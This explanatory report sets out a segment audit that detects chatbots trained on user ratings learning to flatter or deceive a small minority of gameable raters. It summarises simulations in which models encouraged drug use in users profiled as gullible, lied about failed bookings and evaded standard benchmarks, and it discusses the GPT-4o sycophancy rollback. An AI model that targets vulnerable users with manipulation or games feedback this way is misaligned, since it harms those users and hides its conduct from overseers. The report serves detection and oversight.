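# Auditing reward gains by user segment to detect exploitation of a minority of raters

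## How training on user ratings can hide the exploitation of a few

A segment audit is a statistical check on a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings. Developers usually follow such training through the average rating, which can rise because the model has learned to flatter or deceive a small group of users who reward it for doing so, while it treats everyone else well. The audit splits the rise in ratings by group and identifies any group whose share of the rise is larger than its share of users. It then tests whether the model serves those people better or exploits them.

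### The training loop

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. Developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Traditionally, the reward reflects the judgments of paid annotators who compare replies. In reinforcement learning from user feedback, the reward comes from the people who use the product.

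*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop at Meta. It starts with conversations between the public and the current policy, meaning the model that maps a conversation to a reply. Meta used heart emojis as feedback, which users gave to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The team trained a second model on a million messages, most without hearts, to estimate the probability that a reply would earn one. They used this estimate as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The policy then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training pushed it towards the one that scored best. Next, the team ran an A/B test, which randomly assigned users to the old or new version. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and once a developer releases it, its conversations can provide training data for the next round.

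*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a full cycle of this loop takes about five hours for the coding model of the software company Cursor. Writing about another of its models, Cursor called frequent retraining on live data unusual and said that most other providers use static datasets or paid labellers. When Nie, Guan and colleagues trained Meta's social chat characters (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026), they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they kept annotators' preferences as the primary reward and ended up using predicted thumbs-up reactions only to help select training examples. The argument below applies to any of these methods to the extent that it makes well-rated replies more likely.

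A reward gain is the rise in mean reward between two checkpoints. In Meta's test, the version with the most weight on hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline, or roughly 128 per 100,000 messages against 100. Part of that gain did not reflect better replies. The model had begun to close conversations with lines like "bye, sending love!" because users had given hearts to farewells in the past, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Han and colleagues could see this by reading replies, since it appeared in general traffic. But 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages is few enough that a small number of users could supply all of them.

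### Gameable, malicious and careless raters

A rater is anyone whose feedback is used in training, whether an end user or a paid annotator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls users gameable if harmful means, such as flattery or deception, can lead them to give positive feedback. A model engages in feedback gaming when it earns good ratings without giving the rater what the ratings are meant to measure. A segment is a group of raters that an auditor defines by recorded traits, past behaviour or a statistical model. Nobody records gameability itself, so an auditor has to hope that some segment roughly matches the gameable users.

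Raters who can be gamed still give sincere ratings. Some want validation and like replies that offer it. Others rate a reply before its harms appear. Still others cannot see what the model did, which can happen to anybody. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and the simulated customers approved because they could not see the error. Careful raters are misled too. The crowdworkers who rated replies for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) were explicitly told that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

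Malicious raters, who rate strategically to make the model misbehave, are a different problem. Williams and colleagues list them among the sources of imperfect feedback, but this report treats them separately from gameable raters, who are victims rather than attackers. Discarding a victim's ratings doesn't necessarily stop the harm. Careless raters matter less than one might expect. Someone who clicks thumbs-up at random, or on everything, favours no reply over any other, so their ratings add noise without changing the direction of training.

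*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that gameable raters exist outside simulations. The study examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and flagged those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Flagged interactions drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. So did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs, which is consistent with users approving sincerely without noticing the harm. Approval fell below the baseline when users had acted on the model's words against their own values, which they often said they regretted. The study is observational, so it cannot show how the same person would have rated a better reply. In a separate sample of general traffic, about one interaction in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is a rate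 per interaction rather than per person, and a vulnerable user isn't necessarily gameable, but it gives a rough sense of how small the group at risk could be.

### Why an average favours unequal treatment

Suppose a user describes a bad plan, and the policy can give either an honest reply, h, or a flattering one, f. Write O(h) and O(f) for the average rewards that ordinary raters give these replies, and G(h) and G(f) for the averages from gameable raters. Ordinary raters prefer the honest reply, so O(h) is larger than O(f); gameable raters prefer flattery, so G(f) is larger than G(h). Gameable raters supply a share p of all ratings. A policy that is honest with everyone earns a mean reward of

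(1 − p) × O(h) + p × G(h)

and a policy that is honest with ordinary raters but flatters gameable ones earns

(1 − p) × O(h) + p × G(f).

The second exceeds the first by p × [G(f) − G(h)], which is positive for every p above zero. A smaller group makes the difference smaller, but the policy that treats people differently still scores higher. The same holds with more groups and more replies, because the mean is a weighted sum with one term per group. If the policy can choose its reply to each group separately, it maximises the sum by giving each group the reply that group rates highest. Williams and colleagues make this point about their own set-up, where only a policy that exploits the gameable users can reach the maximum reward.

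Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be 2%, O(h) = 0.70, O(f) = 0.30, G(h) = 0.40 and G(f) = 0.90.

| Policy | Mean reward (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.694 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.312 |
| Honest with ordinary raters, flatters gameable ones | 0.704 |

A model that flatters only the few raters whose approval can be won that way raises mean approval by one percentage point. This looks like a modest, healthy improvement, even though approval within that small group has more than doubled. If the model flattered everyone, the severe damage would show up on any dashboard.

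All of this depends on the policy being able to tell the groups apart. If it has to give everyone the same reply, flattery raises the average rating only when the gameable raters' extra approval outweighs the ordinary raters' disapproval. With the numbers above, that requires more than 44% of raters to be gameable. The ordinary raters' disapproval therefore protects the gameable minority until the policy has a cue to distinguish them, and even a weak cue can be enough. The same 44% threshold applies within any set of conversations that share a cue. If just under half of the people who say they trust the chatbot more than their friends are gameable, flattery raises the average rating in conversations that contain that remark, even though only 2% of all raters are gameable.

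In theory, the usual safeguard against over-optimisation doesn't help much either. Developers commonly penalise a policy for drifting from the model it started as, and Meta did so in the loop described above. But this penalty is also averaged over conversations. A policy that changes its behaviour in 2% of conversations incurs about 2% of the penalty it would incur for making the same change in all of them, so the penalty shrinks in proportion to the reward gain.

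In practice, a small group might escape exploitation because training may never find the exploit. Gameable raters supply few examples, and user feedback is noisy; Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to make any progress. The algebra gives the maximum but doesn't establish whether a real training run reaches it, so it matters that Williams and colleagues saw targeting emerge in simulation when only 2% of users were gameable.

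The algebra above also holds whether or not f is harmful. For example, f could be "a slower explanation with more examples" and the small group could be beginners. Good personalisation and exploitation raise the mean in the same way, so a concentrated gain is a reason to investigate but not proof of exploitation.

### What the policy can learn about its rater

End users rate replies in their own conversations, and those conversations may show that a user is lonely, very trusting, or already committed to a bad idea. Meta's reward model took in up to ten turns of history along with each reply, so it could have learned that certain kinds of users rate certain kinds of replies highly. Products that remember users across sessions provide even more information about them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a finding by Jain and colleagues that models often agree with users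 more readily when given a profile built from memory of that user.

Paid annotators are harder to single out. Williams and colleagues point out that the policy generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. In what Nie and colleagues call static annotation, the annotator reads a finished conversation and judges the final reply. Any cues in the text describe the user who wrote it, not the annotator who gives the reward. The policy can still exploit weaknesses that annotators share (the dead web links are an example), but it mostly can't exploit a weakness peculiar to one of them.

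The protection weakens when annotators chat with the model themselves. Nie and colleagues also used this method, which they called interactive-chat annotation, and so did *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the latter, crowdworkers wrote their own messages and picked the better of two replies at each turn. At one stage, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, and in the later phase the researchers updated the models about once a week. With so few people writing so much, a policy could in principle learn to recognise a prolific worker's style or favourite topics. Nothing in that work suggests this happened, but an audit of annotator feedback should treat annotators who write their own prompts much as it treats users.

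### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings misleading a major developer is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

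The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

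OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and none of the evaluations used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test on a small number of users. Aggregate metrics such as thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive metrics and launched, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

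Accounts differ on how strongly staff warned against the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, had also made users more likely to return daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone had found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good average results more weight than the judgment of people who had talked to the model.

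OpenAI did not report that a minority of users caused the sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the problem as one of a default personality shared by 500 million weekly users. The episode is not evidence of targeting, but it shows that average metrics can miss bad behavior. Thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, each averaged over everyone in the test, all looked fine for a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. An exploit confined to a few percent of users would move those averages less than a change affecting everyone, and expert testers would probably never trigger it unless they happened to write like the people it targets.

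### What the audit asks

The audit compares two checkpoints to determine whether a small group of raters produced a disproportionate share of the reward gain and, if so, whether the model earned those ratings by serving the group better or by exploiting it. No developer seems to have published an account of running the whole procedure. Simulations provide evidence for the threat, but much of the rest relies on ordinary statistics that nobody appears to have tested together for this purpose.

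An auditor needs each rating, the conversation it refers to, the checkpoint that wrote the reply, and a rater identifier, which can be a pseudonym as long as it stays the same over time. Sharma and colleagues had to examine chats individually for privacy reasons, and data in that form cannot show whether the same few people keep supplying the gains. The auditor should also count the conversations that drew no rating, since an increase in how often people rate can look like an increase in approval. Topic labels are a poor substitute for the identifier. When Han and colleagues broke down their A/B result by use case, the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. This is suggestive, but each use case includes many kinds of people.

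The work then runs in this order:

1. Measure the reward gain between the two checkpoints.
2. Sort raters into segments, preferably on information that predates the newer checkpoint, so that the ratings under suspicion do not define the groups.
3. Check that each segment holds enough ratings to distinguish a real change from noise.
4. Split the gain by segment, and separate higher ratings within segments from a change in who is rating.
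5. Where a segment's share looks too large, compare its ratings with an independent quality score, meaning a measure of reply quality that does not come from those raters. Run paired-prompt tests as well, which compare the policy's replies to two prompts that differ only in a cue about the user.
6. Search the feedback for unusual patterns that the chosen segments would have missed.
7. Decide whether to release the checkpoint, hold it back or change the reward.

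## Evidence that models learn to target a small group of raters

Average reward is highest when a policy flatters only the people who reward flattery, but a real training run might never find that policy. The model has to produce the harmful reply by chance, earn a high rating for it, and detect some difference between the users who like it and those who don't. The best evidence that training can produce such a policy comes from simulations by Williams and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Data from real products supports parts of this account but doesn't show a model learning to target particular users.

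### Four simulated products

The team picked four kinds of conversation in which they expected user ratings to reward bad behaviour:

- In therapy-talk, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. Some of these users want encouragement to give in to it.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.
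- In action-advice, a user wonders whether to do something risky, such as trying smoking or skipping medication, and reports back after deciding. People who take the risk enjoy it, which can lift their later ratings.
- In political-questions, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that give away their own.

Each of these covered several topics (twelve for therapy-talk, for example). Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote thousands of openings per topic, about 128,000 in all. This was enough that the model in training never saw the same opening twice, so it couldn't score well by memorising particular users.

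A language model also stood in for the person giving the rating. In most of the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, read each reply from the user's point of view and scored it from 1 to 10. The team averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which removed much of the randomness that real ratings have.

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. The assistant in training was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which at first behaved well almost everywhere because of its safety training. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the downsides of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. It had been shown no examples of this behavior. The training method explores only through random variation in the model's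 own replies, and small variations were apparently enough to lead it from safe answers to very harmful ones. Training can therefore find the exploit, at least for a small model with a clear reward.

In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers call the assumption that all users are gameable "highly unrealistic". It is most plausible for bookings, because users cannot see a hidden error message, and least plausible for therapy, where many people would presumably rate a hard truth above encouragement to relapse. They therefore used therapy-talk to test what happens when only some users are gameable.

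### How iterated KTO works

Many methods of training on human feedback need two replies to the same prompt and a judgment about which is better. Thumbs ratings don't provide this, because a user sees one reply and clicks up, clicks down or does nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is designed for this kind of data. It trains the model on single replies labeled good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

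Williams and colleagues ran KTO in a loop:

1. The current model holds a conversation from each of a new sample of openings.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations.
3. The top sixteenth become thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth become thumbs-down examples. The team discards everything in between.
4. The model trains once on those examples, and the new version goes back to step 1.

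The team trained the model until the average rating stopped rising, then tested the checkpoint with the highest average. A developer monitoring the average rating would plausibly pick the same checkpoint.

For step 3, the researchers wanted sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like those in a real product, but the simulated users were very bad at giving them. As a workaround, the researchers ranked the conversations and treated the highest and lowest as the ones people would have rated.

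In earlier experiments the team used a variant of expert iteration, which trains only on the best conversations. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. They argue that imperfect feedback is the root cause, rather than anything specific to KTO, and that a stronger training method would make the manipulation more effective. That seems right as far as incentives go. But both methods they tried keep only extreme conversations, so the comparison provides little evidence about methods that learn from every rating.

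### Building users who can be gamed

The gameable and non-gameable users differed in what they rewarded. In the simulated rater's instructions for the overspending topic, a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while a non-gameable user would like it to tell them not to. The rest of the rating instructions were the same. For example, both users hated replies that refused to engage or felt scripted.

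The gameable and non-gameable users also differed in what the assistant could see about them. Each conversation began with notes imitating a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes gave the user's name, age, job, history and habits of thought, and ended with two character traits. One gameable user, an IT manager trying to give up smoking, tended "to follow suggestions without questioning". A non-gameable user, a nurse with a lottery habit, was described as compassionate and keen to keep learning. Their opening messages reflected the same difference. The nurse asked for help to break free of her addiction, while the IT manager wondered whether there was any point in quitting now.

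This made the assistant's task fairly easy, because it could read a user's gullibility more or less directly from a short profile instead of inferring it from scattered remarks.

### What happened when 2% of users were gameable

With these profiles, the team trained models on populations with different shares of gameable users. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

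The researchers illustrate this with two nearly identical versions of a user named Mateo, who works in a kitchen. He has shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and he wants to control his anger. When his profile describes him as independent, the trained model praises him for recognising the harm and offers to explore the causes. When it describes him as gullible, the same model blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance. The users in training had entirely different stories, so this pair is only an illustration.

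In a related check, a model from a run with 10% gameable users told a user who had never taken methamphetamine not to start. When the team added only two traits to the user's profile, dependence on the chatbot's guidance and a tendency to treat its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

The preprint of *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states that training "will" learn to target the gameable group, and that the effect shows little sign of fading when the group is smaller than 2% of users. The later conference version makes the more modest claim that training "can" learn to do so, and its description of the result omits the remark about smaller groups. The 2% figure is best read as a share at which targeting occurred in one set-up that favoured it, not as a threshold below which users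 are safe or a prediction for other products.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged how harmful each conversation was. For milder topics such as overeating, it often didn't count encouragement as harmful unless the profile showed that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that without this information, the measured rate of harm could not have exceeded about 85%. An auditor who hides the user's profile from a judge to keep it impartial could therefore undercount the harm.

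### How 2% of users could supply a third of the examples

Keeping only the top sixteenth of conversations can greatly increase a small group's influence. If 2% of users are gameable, they account for 32 of every 1,600 conversations, of which 100 are kept. Once the model has learned to flatter these users, and if they rate flattery higher than anyone else rates anything, all 32 of their conversations could be among the 100 kept. The 2% of users who are gameable would then supply 32% of the positive examples.

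Something similar could happen even earlier at the bottom of the ranking. The assistant starts out honest, and gameable users dislike honest advice about their plans, so their conversations might make up as much as a third of the negative examples in the first rounds. Training would then push the model away from honesty with these users before it had ever flattered them. This is an inference from the method, because the researchers don't report the make-up of the training examples.

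The full amplification was possible only if conversations with gameable and non-gameable users were ranked together. The published algorithm does this by ranking all of a round's conversations in one pool. Ranking each topic separately would also allow it, if each topic's ranking included both groups. But the paper's settings specify 160 sampled openings "per environment", and its list of environments appears to count the gameable and non-gameable versions of each therapy topic separately. The paper leaves unclear whether the code also ranked those versions separately. If it did, gameable users would have supplied about 2% of the positive examples, however highly they rated the replies.

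If the groups did compete, the experiment is weaker evidence about training methods that give each rating equal weight. Under those methods, a 2% group contributes 2% of the signal, so the exploit might take much longer to emerge, or might not emerge at all because of noise. If the groups didn't compete, the result is more impressive, because the model learned to target people who made up only 2% of its positive examples.

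Real products could produce the same amplification without any ranking, because most users never rate anything. The p in the earlier algebra is a share of ratings, so a small group that rates often can have a large p. As an invented example, suppose 2% of users give a heart to 1% of the messages they receive, and everyone else gives one to 0.08%. If both groups receive the same number of messages per person, hearts appear on about 0.1% of messages overall, as they did at Meta, but the 2% group supplies a fifth of them.

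### Planted cues and subtler ones

The researchers planted the cue that identified gullible users, and real users don't come with a note saying that they believe whatever a chatbot tells them. To address this, the researchers ran follow-up experiments in which the difference between the groups was less obvious or had nothing to do with gullibility. Half of the users in these experiments were gameable.

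| What distinguished the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| No memory notes, but fairly clear differences in the opening message | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes |
| No memory notes, and only slight differences in the opening message | The model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but had no trouble with two |
| Identical openings, so that only the user's next message could differ | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with other users |
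| Memory notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |

In the most surprising result, the model learned to treat users who liked red as gameable. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, as shown by details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The researchers suspect that a word like "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful, which slows its discovery of the exploit, whereas a taste for red does not. For an audit, this means that the trait a model uses to pick its targets may look nothing like a vulnerability and only has to correlate with generous ratings for harmful replies.

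The experiment with identical openings is the most realistic in one respect, because the model had to work out during the conversation what kind of user it was talking to. The model also made many mistakes. Those mistakes matter little when half of all users are gameable, but they would matter much more if only 2% were.

Suppose the model kept the same error rates in a population of 10,000 with 200 gameable users. It would harm 150 of those 200, and 1,960 of the other 9,800. Only about 7% of the people receiving harmful replies would be gameable. With the invented ratings from the earlier illustration, where flattery gains 0.5 with a gameable user and loses 0.4 with anyone else, average reward would fall. To raise average reward while still harming 150 gameable users, the model would have to cut its error rate on everyone else from 20% to below 2%. Training might achieve that, since it penalises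 every mistake, or the model might abandon the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the two rates to shift with the share of gameable users.

So the follow-ups answer only part of the objection. The 2% experiment used explicit profiles, and the experiments with subtle cues used a population in which half the users were gameable. None of them tested a small gameable group with faint cues, which is the case most like a general-purpose chatbot. Products with long-term memory are closer to the 2% experiment, because they may store similar explicit descriptions of users.

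### Why standard benchmarks missed the damage

To see whether ordinary safety tests would catch a model that recommends drugs to gullible people, the team ran three public benchmarks on their trained models. The first measures how far accuracy on factual questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of maths becomes more positive when, for example, the user claims to have written it. The third estimates the chance that at least one of 25 completions of an unfinished sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

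| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on the benchmarks than the model the team started with, and if anything very slightly better. One would expect this if the behaviour depends on a cue, because the benchmark questions contain no profile of a gullible user to trigger it. Security researchers call this kind of hidden, conditional behaviour a backdoor. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but ordinary training on ratings produced this one by accident.

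Concealment is only part of the explanation. The booking model lied to its users without needing to single any out, and its benchmark scores still didn't change, so these benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of harm even when it's widespread. A fixed test that included the right cue would presumably find a targeted exploit, but the cue is hard to know in advance, and nobody would think to try a favourite colour.

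The researchers conclude that developers need to check a model's replies on the same kind of conversations it was trained on. Developers who train models on user ratings already have these conversations, but outsiders generally can't run the check because they lack access to them.

The model's own explanations were also unreliable. The team gave the model from the 10% run a private scratchpad and asked it to reason about its motives before replying. For one gameable user with a methamphetamine addiction, it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The researchers saw this willingness to manipulate quite often, but the model nearly always justified it as being for the user's own good. Someone searching the reasoning for openly hostile intent would therefore miss most cases. The scratchpad instructions were also extreme, pressing the model to keep questioning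 its motives, and the researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Models generally carried the harmful behaviour over to topics they hadn't trained on, and occasionally to a different product. For instance, a model trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings. This spread could make a targeted exploit easier to notice, since a model that learns to flatter gullible people about gambling may also flatter them about other things.

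### Simulated users and small models

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some features of the simulation are clearly artificial, such as booking tools that always fail and users who reliably feel wonderful after skipping their medication. Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and they don't claim to measure how often it happens. They also cite the 2% result to argue that simulated users only need to resemble a small minority of real people. Finally, they argue that the experiment would be hard to run on real people because it would mean repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage someone to relapse.

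These replies address the objection that most people aren't like the simulated gameable users better than they address the noise in real feedback. A simulated gameable user wants the same thing every time and rates every conversation, while a real person might reward flattery one day, resent it the next, and then rate nothing for weeks. The simulated raters were also mostly the same model as the assistant in training, so the assistant may have been unusually good at predicting what they would reward. Both differences would make the exploit easier to learn than in a real product.

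*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human judgments can teach a model to mislead its evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues cite this as evidence from real people, and regard it as a conservative guide because a model usually knows less about a paid annotator than about a user. The study is useful evidence that people's ratings can be gamed, but it doesn't bear on targeting, because the model misled evaluators in general and didn't pick out the most gullible.

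Another objection is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a small model even in 2024. The team repeated their training on three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Harmful behaviour increased substantially in these models too, even though the team had tuned the training less. But the published Gemma results cover only the four basic environments, not the mixtures with a few gameable users, so the evidence for targeting a 2% minority comes from Llama.

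It isn't obvious whether a larger model would target a small group of raters more or less. A more capable model ought to be better at reading people, which would help it target the group using subtle cues. But it may also have safety training that is harder to undo, and its developer would probably combine user ratings with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did. Only an experiment that trains a recent model on ratings from a mixed population would settle this.

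*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, tested six finished frontier models on 13,590 scenarios across six environments. It reports that such models manipulate users without being asked to when trust is high, which suggests the tendency hasn't disappeared with scale. But the study didn't train the models on ratings or look for a minority of targets, so it neither confirms nor undermines the 2% result. Its title also warns auditors that a model's good conduct in one setting may be weak evidence of its conduct in another.

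### What real conversations add

The largest body of field data comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude using software that lets researchers study patterns without reading individual chats. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe cases were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

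Severe vulnerability appeared in one interaction in 300, or about 0.33%, which is a sixth of the gameable group's share in the simulation. This rate measures interactions, not people, but if the gameable group were that small, it could supply at most about 5% of the positive examples, even under the ranking that favours it most. A model would then have much less data for learning a targeted exploit than it did in the simulation.

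Conversations that showed stronger signs of vulnerability or other risk factors also tended to have greater potential for distortion, and the distortion more often seemed to have actually happened. Targeting would produce this pattern, but so would a model that treated everyone alike if vulnerable people asked for different things. In some of the conversations, for example, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied them. Claude might have given the same help to anyone who asked.

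The extra thumbs-up for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion are also ambiguous. The argument about average reward holds only if the same person prefers the flattering reply to the honest one, but the thumbs data compares different people in different conversations. Users who confide their relationship troubles might give more thumbs-up whatever reply they get.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to the right comparison in a separate test on artificial prompts, where they compared different replies to the same prompt instead of different conversations. Their judge was a preference model, which scores replies and supplies the reward in training, rather than a user. Although this model was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort. This suggests that replacing thumbs ratings with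 a conventional reward model doesn't fully stop training from rewarding such replies.

Since the researchers could examine only single conversations, a thousand approving ratings of harmful replies could have come from a thousand people each having a bad day or from fifty people who reward flattery every time. The fifty would be a stable group that a policy could learn about and an auditor could find. If the ratings came from a thousand people, gameability would be more like a passing state, and grouping people by their long-run traits could miss it. Sharma and colleagues also note that the mix of people who submit feedback may have changed over the period they studied.

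Companion apps provide some circumstantial evidence. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do terrible things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, reported in 2023, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. The researchers think training for engagement could have caused the chatbots' behaviour. But companion apps probably also attract more lonely and distressed people than other chatbots do, and a handful of news stories can't distinguish between these explanations.

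Meta's two accounts show how feedback from real users affects training. The overused farewells are a clear but harmless case of a model finding a shortcut to people's approval. Noise in user signals deterred Meta from using them as the main reward for its social characters. That noise makes an exploit harder for a model to learn, especially one that works on only a few people, but it also makes the exploit harder to see in the ratings if the model does learn it.

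## Splitting a reward gain by segment

Suppose an auditor has the ratings from two checkpoints and has put every rater into exactly one segment. Choosing good segments is hard, but simple arithmetic can then divide the reward gain among them and separate a real rise in approval from a change in who is rating.

### The formula

Each segment has a share of the total, w, and a mean reward of its own, r. Multiplying the two for every segment and adding up the results gives the overall mean. At the new checkpoint the segment has a share w′ and a mean reward r′, so its part of the overall mean has changed by w′r′ − wr. An identity separates the change in reward from the change in share:

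w′r′ − wr = (w + w′)/2 × (r′ − r) + (r + r′)/2 × (w′ − w)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, because the cross terms cancel. Adding up over all segments gives the whole reward gain:

reward gain = sum of (average share × change in reward) + sum of (average reward × change in share)

The first sum is the within-segment gain, which comes from ratings rising inside segments. The second is the composition effect, which comes from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose enthusiasts approve of 90% of replies and everyone else approves of 60%. If enthusiasts grow from 10% to 20% of all ratings, mean approval rises from 63% to 66% through the composition effect alone, since neither group's approval rate changes.

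Demographers have used this method since 1955, when the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". It can be used to calculate, for example, how much of the gap between two populations' death rates comes from one of them being older. In 1973, the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a related method that uses regression to split the wage gap between two groups. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the Oaxaca-Blinder and Kitagawa methods give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

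An audit of thumbs-up ratings by segment fits Kitagawa's case exactly, so it needs no regression. The formula also works for rewards on a continuous scale, since it holds for any weighted mean. For example, *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups* (Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós, 2024) applies it to life expectancy. An auditor could consider several traits at once with the regression version, or with the extension to any number of factors in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*.

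Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only each group's share and rate, not individual records. A developer could therefore give an outside auditor a table of segments without handing over anyone's conversations. The auditor would still have to trust the developer's choice of segments, and a table of averages can't show whether a segment's gain came from most of its members or only a few.

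More segments don't necessarily give a fuller explanation. Dividing raters more finely can move part of the gain from one sum to the other, in either direction. In *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, an earlier version of their paper, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) quote Kitagawa's warning that adding variables doesn't increasingly "explain" the difference between two rates, as it does the variance in a regression.

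### A small group that supplies half the gain

To apply the formula to a hypothetical case, suppose the thumbs-up rate rises from 60% to 61% among 98% of users and from 50% to 95% among the other 2%. The auditor weights every user equally, and neither group's share changes, so there is no composition effect.

| Segment | Share of users | Old approval | New approval | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
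| Most users | 98% | 60% | 61% | 0.98 points |
| Small group | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.90 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 59.8% | 61.68% | 1.88 points |

The small group accounts for 0.90 of the 1.88 points, or about 48% of the gain. The concentration ratio is a segment's share of the gain divided by its share of users, here 48% / 2%, or about 24.

When the auditor weights users equally and the segment's share stays the same, the concentration ratio equals the segment's rise in approval divided by the average rise. A ratio of 1 means that the segment gained as much as the average. Approval rose by 45 points in the small group and by 1.88 points on average, so the small group's ratio is about 24.

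### Weighting by user and by rating

The table above counts each user once, however many ratings they give. Suppose instead that the auditor pools all the ratings, and that the small group gives 6% of them. Most users now contribute 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 points and the small group contributes 0.06 × 45 = 2.70, for a total gain of 3.64 points. The small group's share of the gain rises from 48% to about 74%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

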